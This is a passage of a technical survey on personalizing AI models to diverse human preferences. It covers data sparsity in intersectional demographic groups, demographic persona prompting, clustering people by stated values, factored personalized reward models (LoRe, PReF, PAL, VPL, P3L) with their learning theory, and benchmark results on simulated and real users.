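Occhipinti and colleagues limited profiles to two attributes because narrower profiles have too few annotators. Their data cover two genders, eight age ranges, three races and three levels of education, so combining all four attributes gives 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 possible profiles. If the 971 annotators were spread evenly, each profile would have fewer than seven. Adding an attribute with five values, such as religion, would give 720 profiles with about 1.3 annotators each.

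An estimate from seven people that half of their group finds something offensive has a standard error of 19 percentage points. Reducing that to five points takes 100 people per profile, or 14,400 people for 144 profiles and 72,000 for 720, if recruiters could fill every profile equally. Real samples are far from equal. The politeness data had 24 White women in their sixties with college degrees, but only one person in many other profiles.

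The shortage is worse for any single text. Each text had about six ratings on average, so most of the 144 profiles had no rater for it. Even the six combinations of gender and race had only about one rating each, and one person's rating is weak evidence of how a group's opinions are distributed. Averaging over thousands of texts allows an overall comparison between groups, but it doesn't reliably show what Black women thought of one comment.

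Some groups were too small to test, so the researchers first removed non-binary annotators, Hispanic and Latino annotators, people who had not finished high school, and the two age ranges above 69, each of which had a single annotator. They therefore could not test whether demographic prompts hurt several of the groups most likely to be badly served.

A service with 100 million users would have an average of almost 700,000 per profile, but too few who have both disclosed the four attributes and rated enough responses. A statistical model can need less data if it assumes that the effects of the attributes add up. It then has to estimate 12 differences (one for gender, seven for age, two for race and two for education) instead of a separate value for each of 144 profiles. But this assumption rules out any effect of being a Black woman beyond the separate effects of race and gender, and such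 combined effects are the reason for studying intersections.

Partial pooling gives each group its own estimate but pulls that estimate toward the overall pattern. Xu and Jurgens describe this as a common and often the best-performing approach to modelling annotators. The pull is strongest for groups with the least data, so the estimates for the smallest groups end up looking most like everyone else's.

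### What an average can hide

Aggregate results can look perfect even when a model serves every group badly. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps two groups' preferences and still matches the overall share.

Breaking the results down by one attribute at a time does not always solve this. Suppose four groups of equal size answer a question as follows.

| Group | People who choose A | Model's prediction |
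|---|---|---|
| Older women | 80% | 20% |
| Older men | 20% | 80% |
| Younger women | 20% | 80% |
| Younger men | 80% | 20% |

Women choose A half the time, as do men, older people and younger people, and the model predicts 50% for each of these four groups. An auditor who checks gender and age separately finds nothing wrong, although the prediction for every combination of the two is off by 60 points. Real opinions are unlikely to cancel out exactly, but partial cancellation is enough to make a problem look small.

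*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. The test repeatedly draws three human judgments of each item, replaces one with the model's and checks whether agreement on the panel falls. By default, a model passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. One of the paper's datasets is DICES-350, in which annotators judge whether conversations with a chatbot are safe.

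When the panels came from all the annotators together, four models passed: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B. When the researchers drew panels within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Failing the test is weaker evidence against a model than it may seem, because the test presumes that a model is inadequate until the data show otherwise. A small group with noisy ratings can therefore make even an adequate model fail. Agreement between the human annotators was also low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only at 0.20 or above. But Gemma-3-12B passed among Latinx annotators, so the group's data were good enough for a model to pass. At the least,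 the pooled result gave no grounds for assuming that the other three models would work for this group.

### Evidence that demographic prompts can help

The strongest case for demographic prompts is for predicting the answers of populations rather than individuals. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a country's people would answer a survey question, without training on any survey answers. A language model first selects attributes relevant to the question, always including age and gender. The system then lists the possible combinations of these attributes and removes implausible ones. For each remaining group, a model writes a persona and several different opinions that people in the group might hold. Another model predicts an answer distribution from each opinion, and the system averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

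The evaluation covered 28,763 country-question pairs from 131 countries. The method's error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, which uses a pool of community models, depending on the model and the set of questions. Removing the demographic information while keeping the variety of opinions usually made the results worse, so the labels seem to help.

On the full set of questions, though, removing disagreement within groups by writing only one opinion for each did more damage than removing any other component. Wu and colleagues also compared predictions with survey answers from real people in 724,395 of the 917,876 groups. Using several opinions per group instead of one cut the group-level error by 29.9%, so the improvement didn't come only from errors cancelling in the national total. Both versions used demographic labels, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether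 naming a group brought predictions closer to that group, which is what Occhipinti and colleagues tested.

The weights are another reason for caution. Wu and colleagues had only separate statistics for each attribute, so they estimated the size of each combined group by multiplying the shares. If 20% of a country is over 60 and 30% has a degree, they assume that 6% is both, even if few older people went to university. The system also did slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more. If the predictions and weights were accurate, weighting by size would do better, because a country's answers are the average of its groups' answers weighted by size. The researchers found that predictions were worse for the groups with larger weights.

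Demographic prompts also seem to work better on some questions than others. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), giving models a persona improved their predictions of survey answers when people disagreed a lot, but made them worse when there was little disagreement. The pattern generally held for two families of models, but it was weaker in German surveys than in American ones. This suggests using demographic labels only on contested questions, where developers can weigh a possible benefit against the risk of exaggerating a difference.

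### Clusters, communities and stated values

If named groups are poor guides to disagreement, a developer can instead group people by their judgments. Sorensen and colleagues start with 100 value profiles and predict how a person with each profile would rate every text. Their algorithm then searches for the small set of profiles that best explains everyone's ratings when each person is matched to the best-fitting profile in the set. A new person can be matched in the same way after rating a few texts. Prototype-based reward models apply a similar idea to preference comparisons.

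These clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic attribute, with the same number of groups or fewer. On a safety dataset related to DICES-350, two clusters kept 60% of the useful information in people's ratings, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. People in one of the two clusters tolerated offensive language, and people in the other were sensitive to it. With four clusters, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them. On the political survey, by contrast, the clusters largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives, although the algorithm was given no political labels.

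Clustering kept much less of the information on hate speech and moral judgments, at 20% or somewhat more. The researchers can't tell whether the algorithm missed the right groups or whether people don't fall into a few groups. The algorithm also minimizes total error, so a small group that fits none of the clusters adds little to the total and can go unnoticed. People must also provide ratings before the system can assign them to a cluster, whereas a demographic label is available as soon as someone discloses it.

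Communities that people choose to join, such as the subreddits in earlier research, avoid some of these problems because they often form around shared interests or norms and people can leave them. But their members can disagree as much as members of a demographic group, and the fact that someone reads a gardening forum is little evidence of how an AI model should discuss religion with them.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by country of birth, because people can reflect on their values and revise them but can't choose where they are born. A written profile also lets users see how the system describes them and correct it. If a model infers the profile, the profile may be wrong, because different values can explain the same ratings. Some people would also rather not have their values inferred at all. The researchers suggest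 asking people directly, for example through an interview, so that they can decide what to reveal.

All of these alternatives still need demographic data for testing. Without a record of annotators' ethnicity, Omar and colleagues could not have found the failures among Latinx annotators. Clusters might not have revealed them, since a cluster that cuts across ethnic groups mixes people a model works badly for with people it works well for. Sorensen and colleagues keep demographics for measuring disparities, and Wu and Bodhwani consider them most defensible when used to define and audit a population rather than to assume what its members think.

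A developer can steer the model by a person's own choices or values and use demographics only to check the results. An audit also requires fewer people. To find out whether a model works for Black women, a developer can recruit a few hundred of them for one test instead of 100 people for each of 144 profiles.

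## The theory of learning many people's preferences from few comparisons

A developer who wants to steer a model by a person's own choices instead of a demographic label needs scores that can differ from person to person. Steerable reward models provide such scores without retraining for each user. In early versions, the developer named the qualities that people could ask for. Most newer methods learn those qualities from preference comparisons.

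### Attributes that a developer names

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used three attributes, each with two opposing options. A response could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be brief or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one option from each pair, which gives eight combinations.

The researchers trained six policies, one for each option, on comparisons that GPT-4 made with that option as its only criterion. When a user asks for a combination, the system averages the parameters (the numbers inside each model) of the chosen policies:

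π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + wₙπₙ, where the weights w add up to 1

Training six policies instead of eight saves little. With ten attributes, though, a developer would train 20 policies instead of 1,024.

Averaging parameters is an approximation, because it generally doesn't produce the policy that would score highest on the averaged reward. In a human evaluation with 24 crowdworkers, the merged policies won an average of 55% of their comparisons with five alternatives. Writing the preferences in the prompt won 45%, and a single policy trained on all eight combinations won 59%.

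This approach works only if the developer has thought of the right attributes and users can say how much each one matters to them. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object that few people could supply accurate weights, because preferences are often hard to put into words. Someone may reliably prefer certain responses without knowing why.

### A weighted sum of shared scores

A factored reward model learns both the attributes and the weights from people's choices. It contains K shared scoring functions, and user u's reward for response y to prompt x is

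rᵤ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵤₖ · sₖ(x, y)

Here sₖ is the kth score, shared by all users, and wᵤₖ is the weight user u gives it. These personal rewards then go into the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose there are two shared scores, which happen to measure detail and warmth. Ana's weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and Ben's are the reverse.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
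|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

For Ana the gap is 2 in favour of A, so the model predicts that she picks A 88% of the time. For Ben the gap is 1 in favour of B, so it predicts that he picks A 27% of the time. A single reward model trained equally on both people's choices would predict 57.5% for each of them, so it would favour A even though Ben prefers B.

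To train a factored model, a developer needs comparisons labeled with an ID for the person who made them. Training adjusts the shared scores and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The shared scores are usually computed from an embedding, a list of numbers that an existing reward model produces to represent each prompt and response. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers and eight shared scores, training must learn 32,768 shared numbers plus eight for each user. At four bytes per number, the weights of a hundred million users would take 3.2 gigabytes.

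The system can generate several candidate responses and return the one with the highest reward for that user, or use the reward to guide the policy during generation. Bose and colleagues point out that a developer could also train one policy per shared score and combine the policies, as Personalized Soups does.

### Fitting a new user's weights

When a new user arrives, the system freezes the shared scores and fits only that person's weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe this step for their method, PReF. For each comparison j, let dⱼ be the list of shared scores of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The system looks for the weights w that maximize

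Σⱼ log[1 / (1 + exp(−w · dⱼ))] − (β/2)‖w‖²

The first part rewards weights that make the person's choices likely. The second keeps the weights small, so a few choices don't produce extreme ones. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. Learning the shared scores and the weights together is harder, because the formula multiplies two unknowns and training can settle on a poor solution.

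*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes each comparison as a boundary through the space of possible weights, and the answer shows which side of it the person's weights lie on. Suppose a new user, Cara, picks B over A. Then d = (−3, 2), and if her choices are free of noise, −3w₁ + 2w₂ must be at least zero. If her weights also add up to 1, her weight on detail is at most 0.4. Suppose she then prefers a response with scores (2, 0) to one with scores (0, 1). Her weight on detail must now be at least 0.33, so two well-chosen questions have narrowed its range from between 0 and 1 to between 0.33 and 0.4.

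A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and most choices carry less. An answer carries a full bit only if the model assigned both outcomes equal probability and the person's answer is free of noise. If the model assigns 88% probability to one outcome, the answer supplies at most 0.53 bits on average. Inconsistent choices reduce this much further. If someone picks their preferred kind of response only 60% of the time, one answer supplies about 0.03 bits, even when the model initially assigns equal probability to each possible preference.

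Ten comparisons therefore carry at most ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 kinds of user in the best case. With eight weights to estimate, that is just over one bit per weight, roughly enough to tell whether each is high or low. Ten comparisons are far too few to determine a whole reward model, and they can be useful here only because other people's data have already determined the shared scores.

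Comparisons also give little information about the scale of a person's rewards. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) warn that the learned scale can vary widely between users, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who chooses consistently gets larger weights than one who chooses erratically, regardless of which of them cares more.

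### Choosing which questions to ask

PReF chooses its questions to get more information from each answer. After every answer, it finds the combination of weights that is most uncertain and generates two responses whose shared scores differ along that combination. If Cara's earlier questions all compared long responses with short ones, the next pair might be equally detailed but differ in warmth.

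The system keeps a matrix H = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)dⱼdⱼᵀ + βI, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of the choice in comparison j and I is the identity matrix. H is large in directions that past questions have covered well. The next pair should differ in the direction where H is smallest.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate a user's weights. With simulated users, five answers were enough to beat a standard reward model. But a service has to ask these questions deliberately, for example at sign-up. It can't rely on occasional thumbs-up clicks, because those rate only the responses the user happened to receive.

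### How PAL, LoRe, PReF and VPL differ

PReF and LoRe both use the weighted sum directly. PReF allows weights to be positive or negative. To find a good starting point for training, it arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then extracts the table's main patterns using singular value decomposition. LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so each user's score is a weighted average of the shared scores. It also averages the training loss within each user first, so that people who supplied many comparisons don't dominate. A later paper reports that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published accuracies, so they are not reliable evidence.

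*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes each user as a blend, in this case of prototypes. In one version, the prototypes are points in a space of possible responses, and blending them gives the user's ideal point. The closer a response is to that point, the better it suits the user. This can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something, such as wanting about 200 words rather than 50 or 800, whereas a single weight on length can only rank the shortest or the longest response highest. The other version blends functions that map a prompt to a preferred kind of response, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the weighted sum.

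Chen and colleagues acknowledge that blending can only represent preferences that fall between those of the prototypes. If the prototypes' preferred lengths are 100 and 400 words, a blend can represent a user who prefers any length in between, but not one who prefers 700.

In VPL, the method of Poddar and colleagues, a network called an encoder reads several of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over values of a latent variable, a list of numbers that summarizes the user's preferences. The reward model takes such a list as an extra input and can learn to use it in any way, not only as weights in a sum. The spread of the distribution measures uncertainty about the user's preferences, and the system can use it to choose questions. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes distributions that are far from a common starting distribution.

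That penalty can eliminate personalization. If the reward model learns to predict fairly well without the latent variable, the easiest way for the encoder to reduce the penalty is to give everyone the same distribution, a failure known as posterior collapse. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, cite earlier evidence of this failure and found it in their own experiments. They also point out that VPL's encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons, so a developer has to train another version to use more or fewer.

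| Method | What all users share | What differs by user | How a new user joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Prototype points or mappings | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | The system fits the weights |
| LoRe | Scoring functions | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | The system fits the weights |
| PReF | Scoring functions | Weights of either sign | The user answers chosen questions, and the system fits the weights |
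| VPL | An encoder and a reward model | A latent variable | The encoder reads the user's comparisons |

### Users with opposite tastes

Allowing negative weights matters most when there are few shared scores. Suppose a model has one shared score, which measures formality. Ana likes formal responses and Ben dislikes them. If weights can't be negative, both users' rewards rise with formality or stay flat, so the model can never rank a casual response above a formal one for Ben. If the weights must also add up to 1, everyone's weight is 1 and the model can't personalize. If weights can be negative, Ana's can be +1 and Ben's −1.

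Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* on 60 simulated users who judged the same responses. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct response pairs. With one shared score, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly, about the same as guessing, while their method, which allows negative weights, reached 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two shared scores.

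The second score helps because it can measure the opposite of the first. If one score measures formality and the other informality, non-negative weights on the two can express a preference for either. A model doesn't need an opposite for every score, because K + 1 scores with non-negative weights can express the same preferences as K scores with signed weights. For example, three scores that point in evenly spaced directions on a plane can be combined to favour any direction on it. Requiring non-negative weights is therefore a severe restriction with one shared score but a minor one with ten.

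The restriction to non-negative weights also has a benefit if one of the shared scores measures factual accuracy. With signed weights, a user who often picks pleasant falsehoods could end up with a negative weight on that score. Non-negative weights prevent this, provided that the model has no score that measures the opposite.

Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation from it, so wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ. A new user starts with the average, and the system adds a deviation as comparisons come in. To test whether the deviations improve predictions, they set every δᵤ to zero. This made predictions much worse for the simulated users, but not for the real annotators in the two datasets they tried.

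### What a learned score means

Users might like to see and correct their weights, as they could with a written value profile, but this is difficult because different sets of shared scores can produce the same predictions. For example, we could replace "detail" and "warmth" with "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth". If Ana's weights change to 0.5 and 0.3, and Ben's to 0.5 and −0.3, every reward in the earlier table stays the same. We can't tell which pair of scores is right, however many comparisons we collect. The same is true for any invertible mixing of the scores when weights can take either sign, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the combined direction for a user or the population, never a single score.

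Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined what such components represent in practice. They studied reward models that combine several small scoring functions, called experts, using weights that a router sets for each prompt. A developer can retrain the router on one person's choices. On Reddit questions in four categories, including cooking and fiction, the usual training gave all experts almost equal weight on every prompt. Of the prompts that most strongly activated each expert, 61% belonged to that expert's main category.

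The researchers then changed only the training objective, to favour using few experts at a time and experts that disagree with one another. The figure rose to 85%, while overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. In a separate test of personalization, 50 examples of a new preference raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same model with the usual training. The new objective therefore made the model easier to adapt and the adaptation easier to interpret. But the experts corresponded mostly to subjects and tasks, such as cooking questions, rather than to values such as frankness.

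### Why more people help more than more answers

The theory so far takes good shared scores for granted. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, who use the same weighted sum, analysed how much data it takes to learn a model that works for people outside the training set. Suppose m raters each supply n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's average loss on these data and its true average loss over the population is at most

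(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V₁ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and V₂ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only V₁ is divided by n, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't remove the uncertainty from sampling too few people.

For V₁ = 0.09, V₂ = 0.01, 95% confidence and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.043 when 100 raters supply 100 comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042. With the total still at 10,000 comparisons, the bound falls to 0.013 if 1,000 raters supply ten each, and to 0.009 if 10,000 raters supply one each.

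The last case doesn't carry over directly to training, because the formula applies to a model that is already given. Training a factored model also means estimating every rater's weights, and one comparison per rater is too little for that. A developer would do better to recruit many people and ask each for enough comparisons to estimate their weights. Barreto and colleagues also show that if everyone has the same preferences, a model with user weights has no advantage over a simple one and generally needs more data.

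Chen and colleagues reach a similar result for the ideal-point version of PAL. One part of the error for a new user shrinks as the number of training users grows. The other part shrinks in proportion to √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m is now the number of comparisons from the new user. An earlier analysis without prototypes had the embedding length in place of K, so using prototypes can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. But the proof assumes a linear model and artificial, evenly spread responses, and it requires on the order of the embedding length squared in training users. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that would be about 17 million people if the omitted constant factors were 1.

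### Kang's diversity condition

How the training users differ also matters. If Ana and Ben both weighted detail and warmth equally, their choices would depend only on the sum of the two scores. The model could learn that sum perfectly and still be unable to separate it into detail and warmth. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) turns this observation into a theorem about how fast a system can learn.

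In Kang's setting, a user arrives with a prompt, the system shows some responses, the user picks one, and the system refits the shared scores and all the weights. Regret is the reward that a user would lose by getting the answer the system ranks highest instead of the answer that is actually best for that user. Regret(T) is the expected total after T rounds. The theorem assumes that

- there is a finite set of users, each of whom has a reward that is a weighted sum of K shared scores
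- the weights and scores stay within fixed bounds, and the true ones are among those the system can learn
- for every user and prompt, one answer is best by at least a fixed margin.

Now consider an alternative set of shared scores that is wrong by g(x, y), a list of K errors for each response. User u's choices reveal the mistake only through wᵤ · g(x, y), the error in that user's own reward. Kang's condition is that for some constant c,

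E[(wᵤ · g(x, y))²] ≥ c > 0

The average runs over users, prompts and responses. The inequality has to hold for every alternative that leaves the weights almost unchanged but still gets some users' best answers wrong. This means users must differ along every direction that can change a best answer. It is enough for the matrix G = E[wᵤwᵤᵀ] to have full rank, so that users' weights together span all K directions. For example, Ana's weights (0.8, 0.2) and Ben's (0.2, 0.8) span both directions. If both had (0.5, 0.5), an error of +1 on detail and −1 on warmth would cancel out for both and go undetected.

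When the condition holds, a system that always refits and follows its current best estimate has bounded regret, so Regret(T) ≤ C however long it runs. When the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a worst case in which Regret(T) is at least a constant times log T. The class consists of learners that never make any response too unlikely compared with the starting model. The slowdown is mild, since log T only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

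The diversity condition in the second half of the theorem may be redundant. For data collected in advance, Kang proves fast learning assuming only the bounds and the clear best answer. Under these assumptions, any model that would meaningfully reduce users' reward also predicts their choices measurably worse, so it can be detected with enough data. The same reasoning seems to apply to data collected during use. If so, the assumptions already guarantee the diversity that the theorem requires, and learning can slow down only where one of them fails, for example where two answers are nearly tied.

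The theorem also doesn't show that real people's preferences reduce to a few shared scores, or that their weights differ enough to matter. Real users often have no clear favourite between two responses. The theorem covers a fixed set of returning users, so it doesn't show how well the system would serve a new one. Developers can't check the condition directly, because G depends on the true weights.

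A bounded total can still be large. Kang's main simulation had ten artificial users and ten shared scores. Most mistakes came early, but in the best of three runs the system still made occasional mistakes after 100,000 rounds, or about 10,000 choices per user. All the simulated populations met the diversity condition, so the experiments don't show what happens without it.

The theorem concerns diversity in how people weight the qualities of a response, not demographic diversity. A panel balanced by age, gender and race could still miss a direction if all its members weighted two qualities in the same proportion, and a less balanced panel could cover every direction. To improve the shared scores, a developer would do better to recruit people who disagree about responses.

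### Shared directions without user IDs

Most of these methods need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Kalra and colleagues developed P3L, which can be trained without this information. It represents each comparison as the embedding of the preferred option minus that of the rejected one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and these directions serve as the shared scores. For a new user, P3L gives more weight to directions that predict that person's choices well. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so P3L keeps both each direction and its opposite.

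A weakness of this method is that the directions it finds mostly reflect how the options differ, rather than which options people prefer. If a person had made the opposite choice, the difference would point the other way along the same line. Principal component analysis measures spread along lines, so it finds the same directions whichever options people chose, apart from a correction for the average difference. If responses vary a lot in length and only slightly in frankness, length will come first even if people care only about frankness.

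Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robot control, not on language models, and each simulated user had one specific objective. When a robot arm could reach for four different goals, P3L without IDs predicted 93.5% of new users' choices, compared with 52% for VPL. On a kitchen task with four possible jobs, the figures were 72% and 52%. But good predictions did not always lead to good behaviour. In the kitchen, robots trained on the rewards from P3L without IDs did the job the user wanted only 5% of the time, compared with 66% for a version of P3L that used IDs and 10% for VPL. Leaving out IDs also doesn't make feedback private by itself, since the choices may still reveal something about the people who made them.

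## Reward model tests with simulated users and with real people

A reward model can fit a user's past choices perfectly and still fail to predict the next one, so researchers hold back some of each user's comparisons, train the model on the rest, and count how often it gives the higher score to the response that the user chose. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. If personalization works, a model that tailors its scores to each user should predict choices better than one that gives everybody the same scores. It usually does so by a wide margin with simulated users, but by a small margin or not at all with real people.

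### Who makes the choices

Published tests rely heavily on five datasets. The table's figures for the first three come from *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and those for the last two come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Who makes the choices | Users | Comparisons | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4, following a fixed instruction | 6 | 53,000 | Thousands |
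| PersonalLLM | Existing reward models | 8 | 333,000 | Thousands |
| Reddit TL;DR | Human annotators | 5 | 179,000 | Thousands |
| PRISM | People in 75 countries | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) |

P-SOUPS, the dataset used in Personalized Soups, has six simulated users with opposing demands, so they never all agree on a comparison. A model that always predicts the majority's choice would be right only 51% to 59% of the time, depending on the user.

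*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) created simulated users by weighting 10 existing reward models differently for each user. One user's score for a response might come 70% from the first reward model and 30% from the fourth. When 1,000 such users chose among eight responses, the most popular response won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When the paper instead simulated the users by giving a single reward model 1,000 written personas, the figure was closer to 90%.

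Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a challenging environment for developing algorithms and do not claim that they closely resemble people. These users are easier to learn than people in two ways. They never contradict themselves, and their rewards are built as weighted sums of shared scores, which is the structure a factored reward model assumes.

Reddit TL;DR contains judgments from real people on the narrow task of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators with the most data. All five agreed on about half of the pairs and split three to two on 27%. Predicting the majority's choice would match each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves much less room for personalization to improve accuracy than in P-SOUPS.

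PRISM and Community Alignment represent chatbot users more closely. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", but no two participants judged the same responses. In Community Alignment, people picked the best of four responses, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement directly.

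Some results reported on PRISM come from simulated users rather than PRISM's participants. Shenfeld and colleagues, who developed PReF, needed several judgments of every response pair, so they had language models supply 50 simulated preferences per prompt. Their high scores on PRISM therefore belong with the results from simulated users.

### Eight methods on the same data

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and TL;DR, using Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The methods included one shared reward model, a separate reward model for each user, a shared model given the user's ID, the learned user vectors of Li and colleagues, VPL, and the small prediction network of Zhao and colleagues. Another method retrieved a user's three most relevant past choices and put them in the prompt.

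Differences between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, every method except retrieval did about equally well. The large gaps that papers report between personalization methods may therefore be due as much to the disagreement built into the data as to the methods.

Learned user vectors did best on all three datasets, followed by separate models for each user. Sharing data across users improved accuracy by up to 6% over separate models. This gain is modest, but each user had thousands of comparisons, and sharing helps least when each user has plenty of data. The gain would probably be larger for a service whose users each supply only a handful of comparisons. Retrieval did little better than guessing, which the researchers attribute to the limits of a model of this size.

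The ranking changed for new users. Given 30 to 300 comparisons from a new PersonalLLM user, Zhao and colleagues' network approached the accuracy of separate models trained on a full dataset. But it could not learn the sharply opposed preferences in P-SOUPS, however much data it received. Using the model of the existing user with the most similar choices was barely better than using the shared model.

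Average accuracy also hid how differently the methods performed for one PersonalLLM user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model learned this user's preferences, but the shared model did not. The learned vectors had the best average accuracy but captured this user's preferences only partly. A developer who picks a method by its average accuracy could therefore choose one that serves an unusual user worse than another would.

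### The personalization tax

Training a model on one person's preferences can weaken its existing abilities, a loss that Dong and colleagues call the personalization tax. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better by general standards. Training on simulated users' choices made the model much better at predicting those choices, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. Training on the choices of human TL;DR annotators changed those scores little.

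The loss is probably larger with simulated users than it would be with real people. A simulated user who cares only about brevity never rewards a proof for being correct or a refusal for being careful, so further training does nothing to keep the model's scores for such responses high. Real people usually care about correctness as well as style. The 20% figure also describes a reward model's judgments, and a chatbot trained with that reward model could lose more or less.

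Three studies from 2026 measured related drawbacks in newer models. All three gave the model information about the user instead of retraining it, so they do not repeat Dong and colleagues' experiment.

- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a user profile, retrieved memories or both, and asked questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking, such as arithmetic problems. On the paper's measure of irrelevant personalization, which is the use of personal details that have no bearing on the question, results got 45.9% worse on average. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell most when the models had a profile.
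- *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared assistants that remember past conversations with assistants that don't. Those with a memory complied with harmful requests more often in most categories, although nobody had tampered with the memories. The loss was largest for systems that store detailed episodes and smallest for one that stores more abstract memories.
- *CASTLE* (2026) reports the opposite for students. Models that knew about the student got higher safety scores, and the size of the gain varied a lot between models.

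The last two results can both be true because they concern different kinds of safety. An assistant that knows a student is anxious can avoid advice that would harm that student but not someone else. Knowing about a user can also make a dangerous request look legitimate. Irrelevant personalization is a different measure from RewardBench's safety and reasoning scores, so we can't tell from the 45.9% whether the tax has grown or shrunk since Dong and colleagues measured it.

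### Personal weights that add nothing for real annotators

A personalized reward model can be more accurate than an ordinary one without learning anything about individual users, because training on a new dataset teaches it what most annotators in that dataset like. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, lets researchers separate this effect from personalization by giving every user the average weights and measuring the accuracy that remains.

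The researchers tested Reward Basis Decomposition on 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 response pairs each. Skywork, an existing reward model that stayed frozen, supplied the embeddings. On its own, Skywork predicted 64% of the held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition reached 67%, and the entire gain came from the shared part. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs.

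Training includes a penalty that keeps deviations small, which could have been suppressing the personal part. The researchers tried nine penalty settings, including no penalty, and the personal part still made no difference. It also didn't help the annotators with the most data, either the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

They also tested 60 people who had taken no part in training, learning only a personal deviation for each.

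| Pairs from the new user | Average weights only | With a personal deviation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

The losses are about as large as the variation between runs, except with 10 and 50 pairs, where they are larger. No number of pairs produced a gain. With few pairs, the deviations mostly fitted noise. The average weights worked as well for newcomers as for the people who had supplied the training data. On PRISM, too, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

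A null result like this could mean that the method can't find personal preferences even when they exist. To test that, Eldagla and colleagues took the real PRISM embeddings, divided users into two groups and altered the data so that the groups preferred opposite directions. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A user's own direction was right 88% of the time, against 57% for one direction shared by all users. The method also recovered preferences in a fully artificial population, where a user's own direction outperformed another user's by 40 points.

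The planted preferences were strong, and in PRISM they divided people into only two groups. Even in the artificial population, the method matched only about half of the users to their own direction rather than somebody else's. The experiments rule out a broken method and strong, simple differences between annotators. Weaker preferences could still exist, as could ones that the embeddings do not represent in this form.

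### A formatting error in LoRe's code

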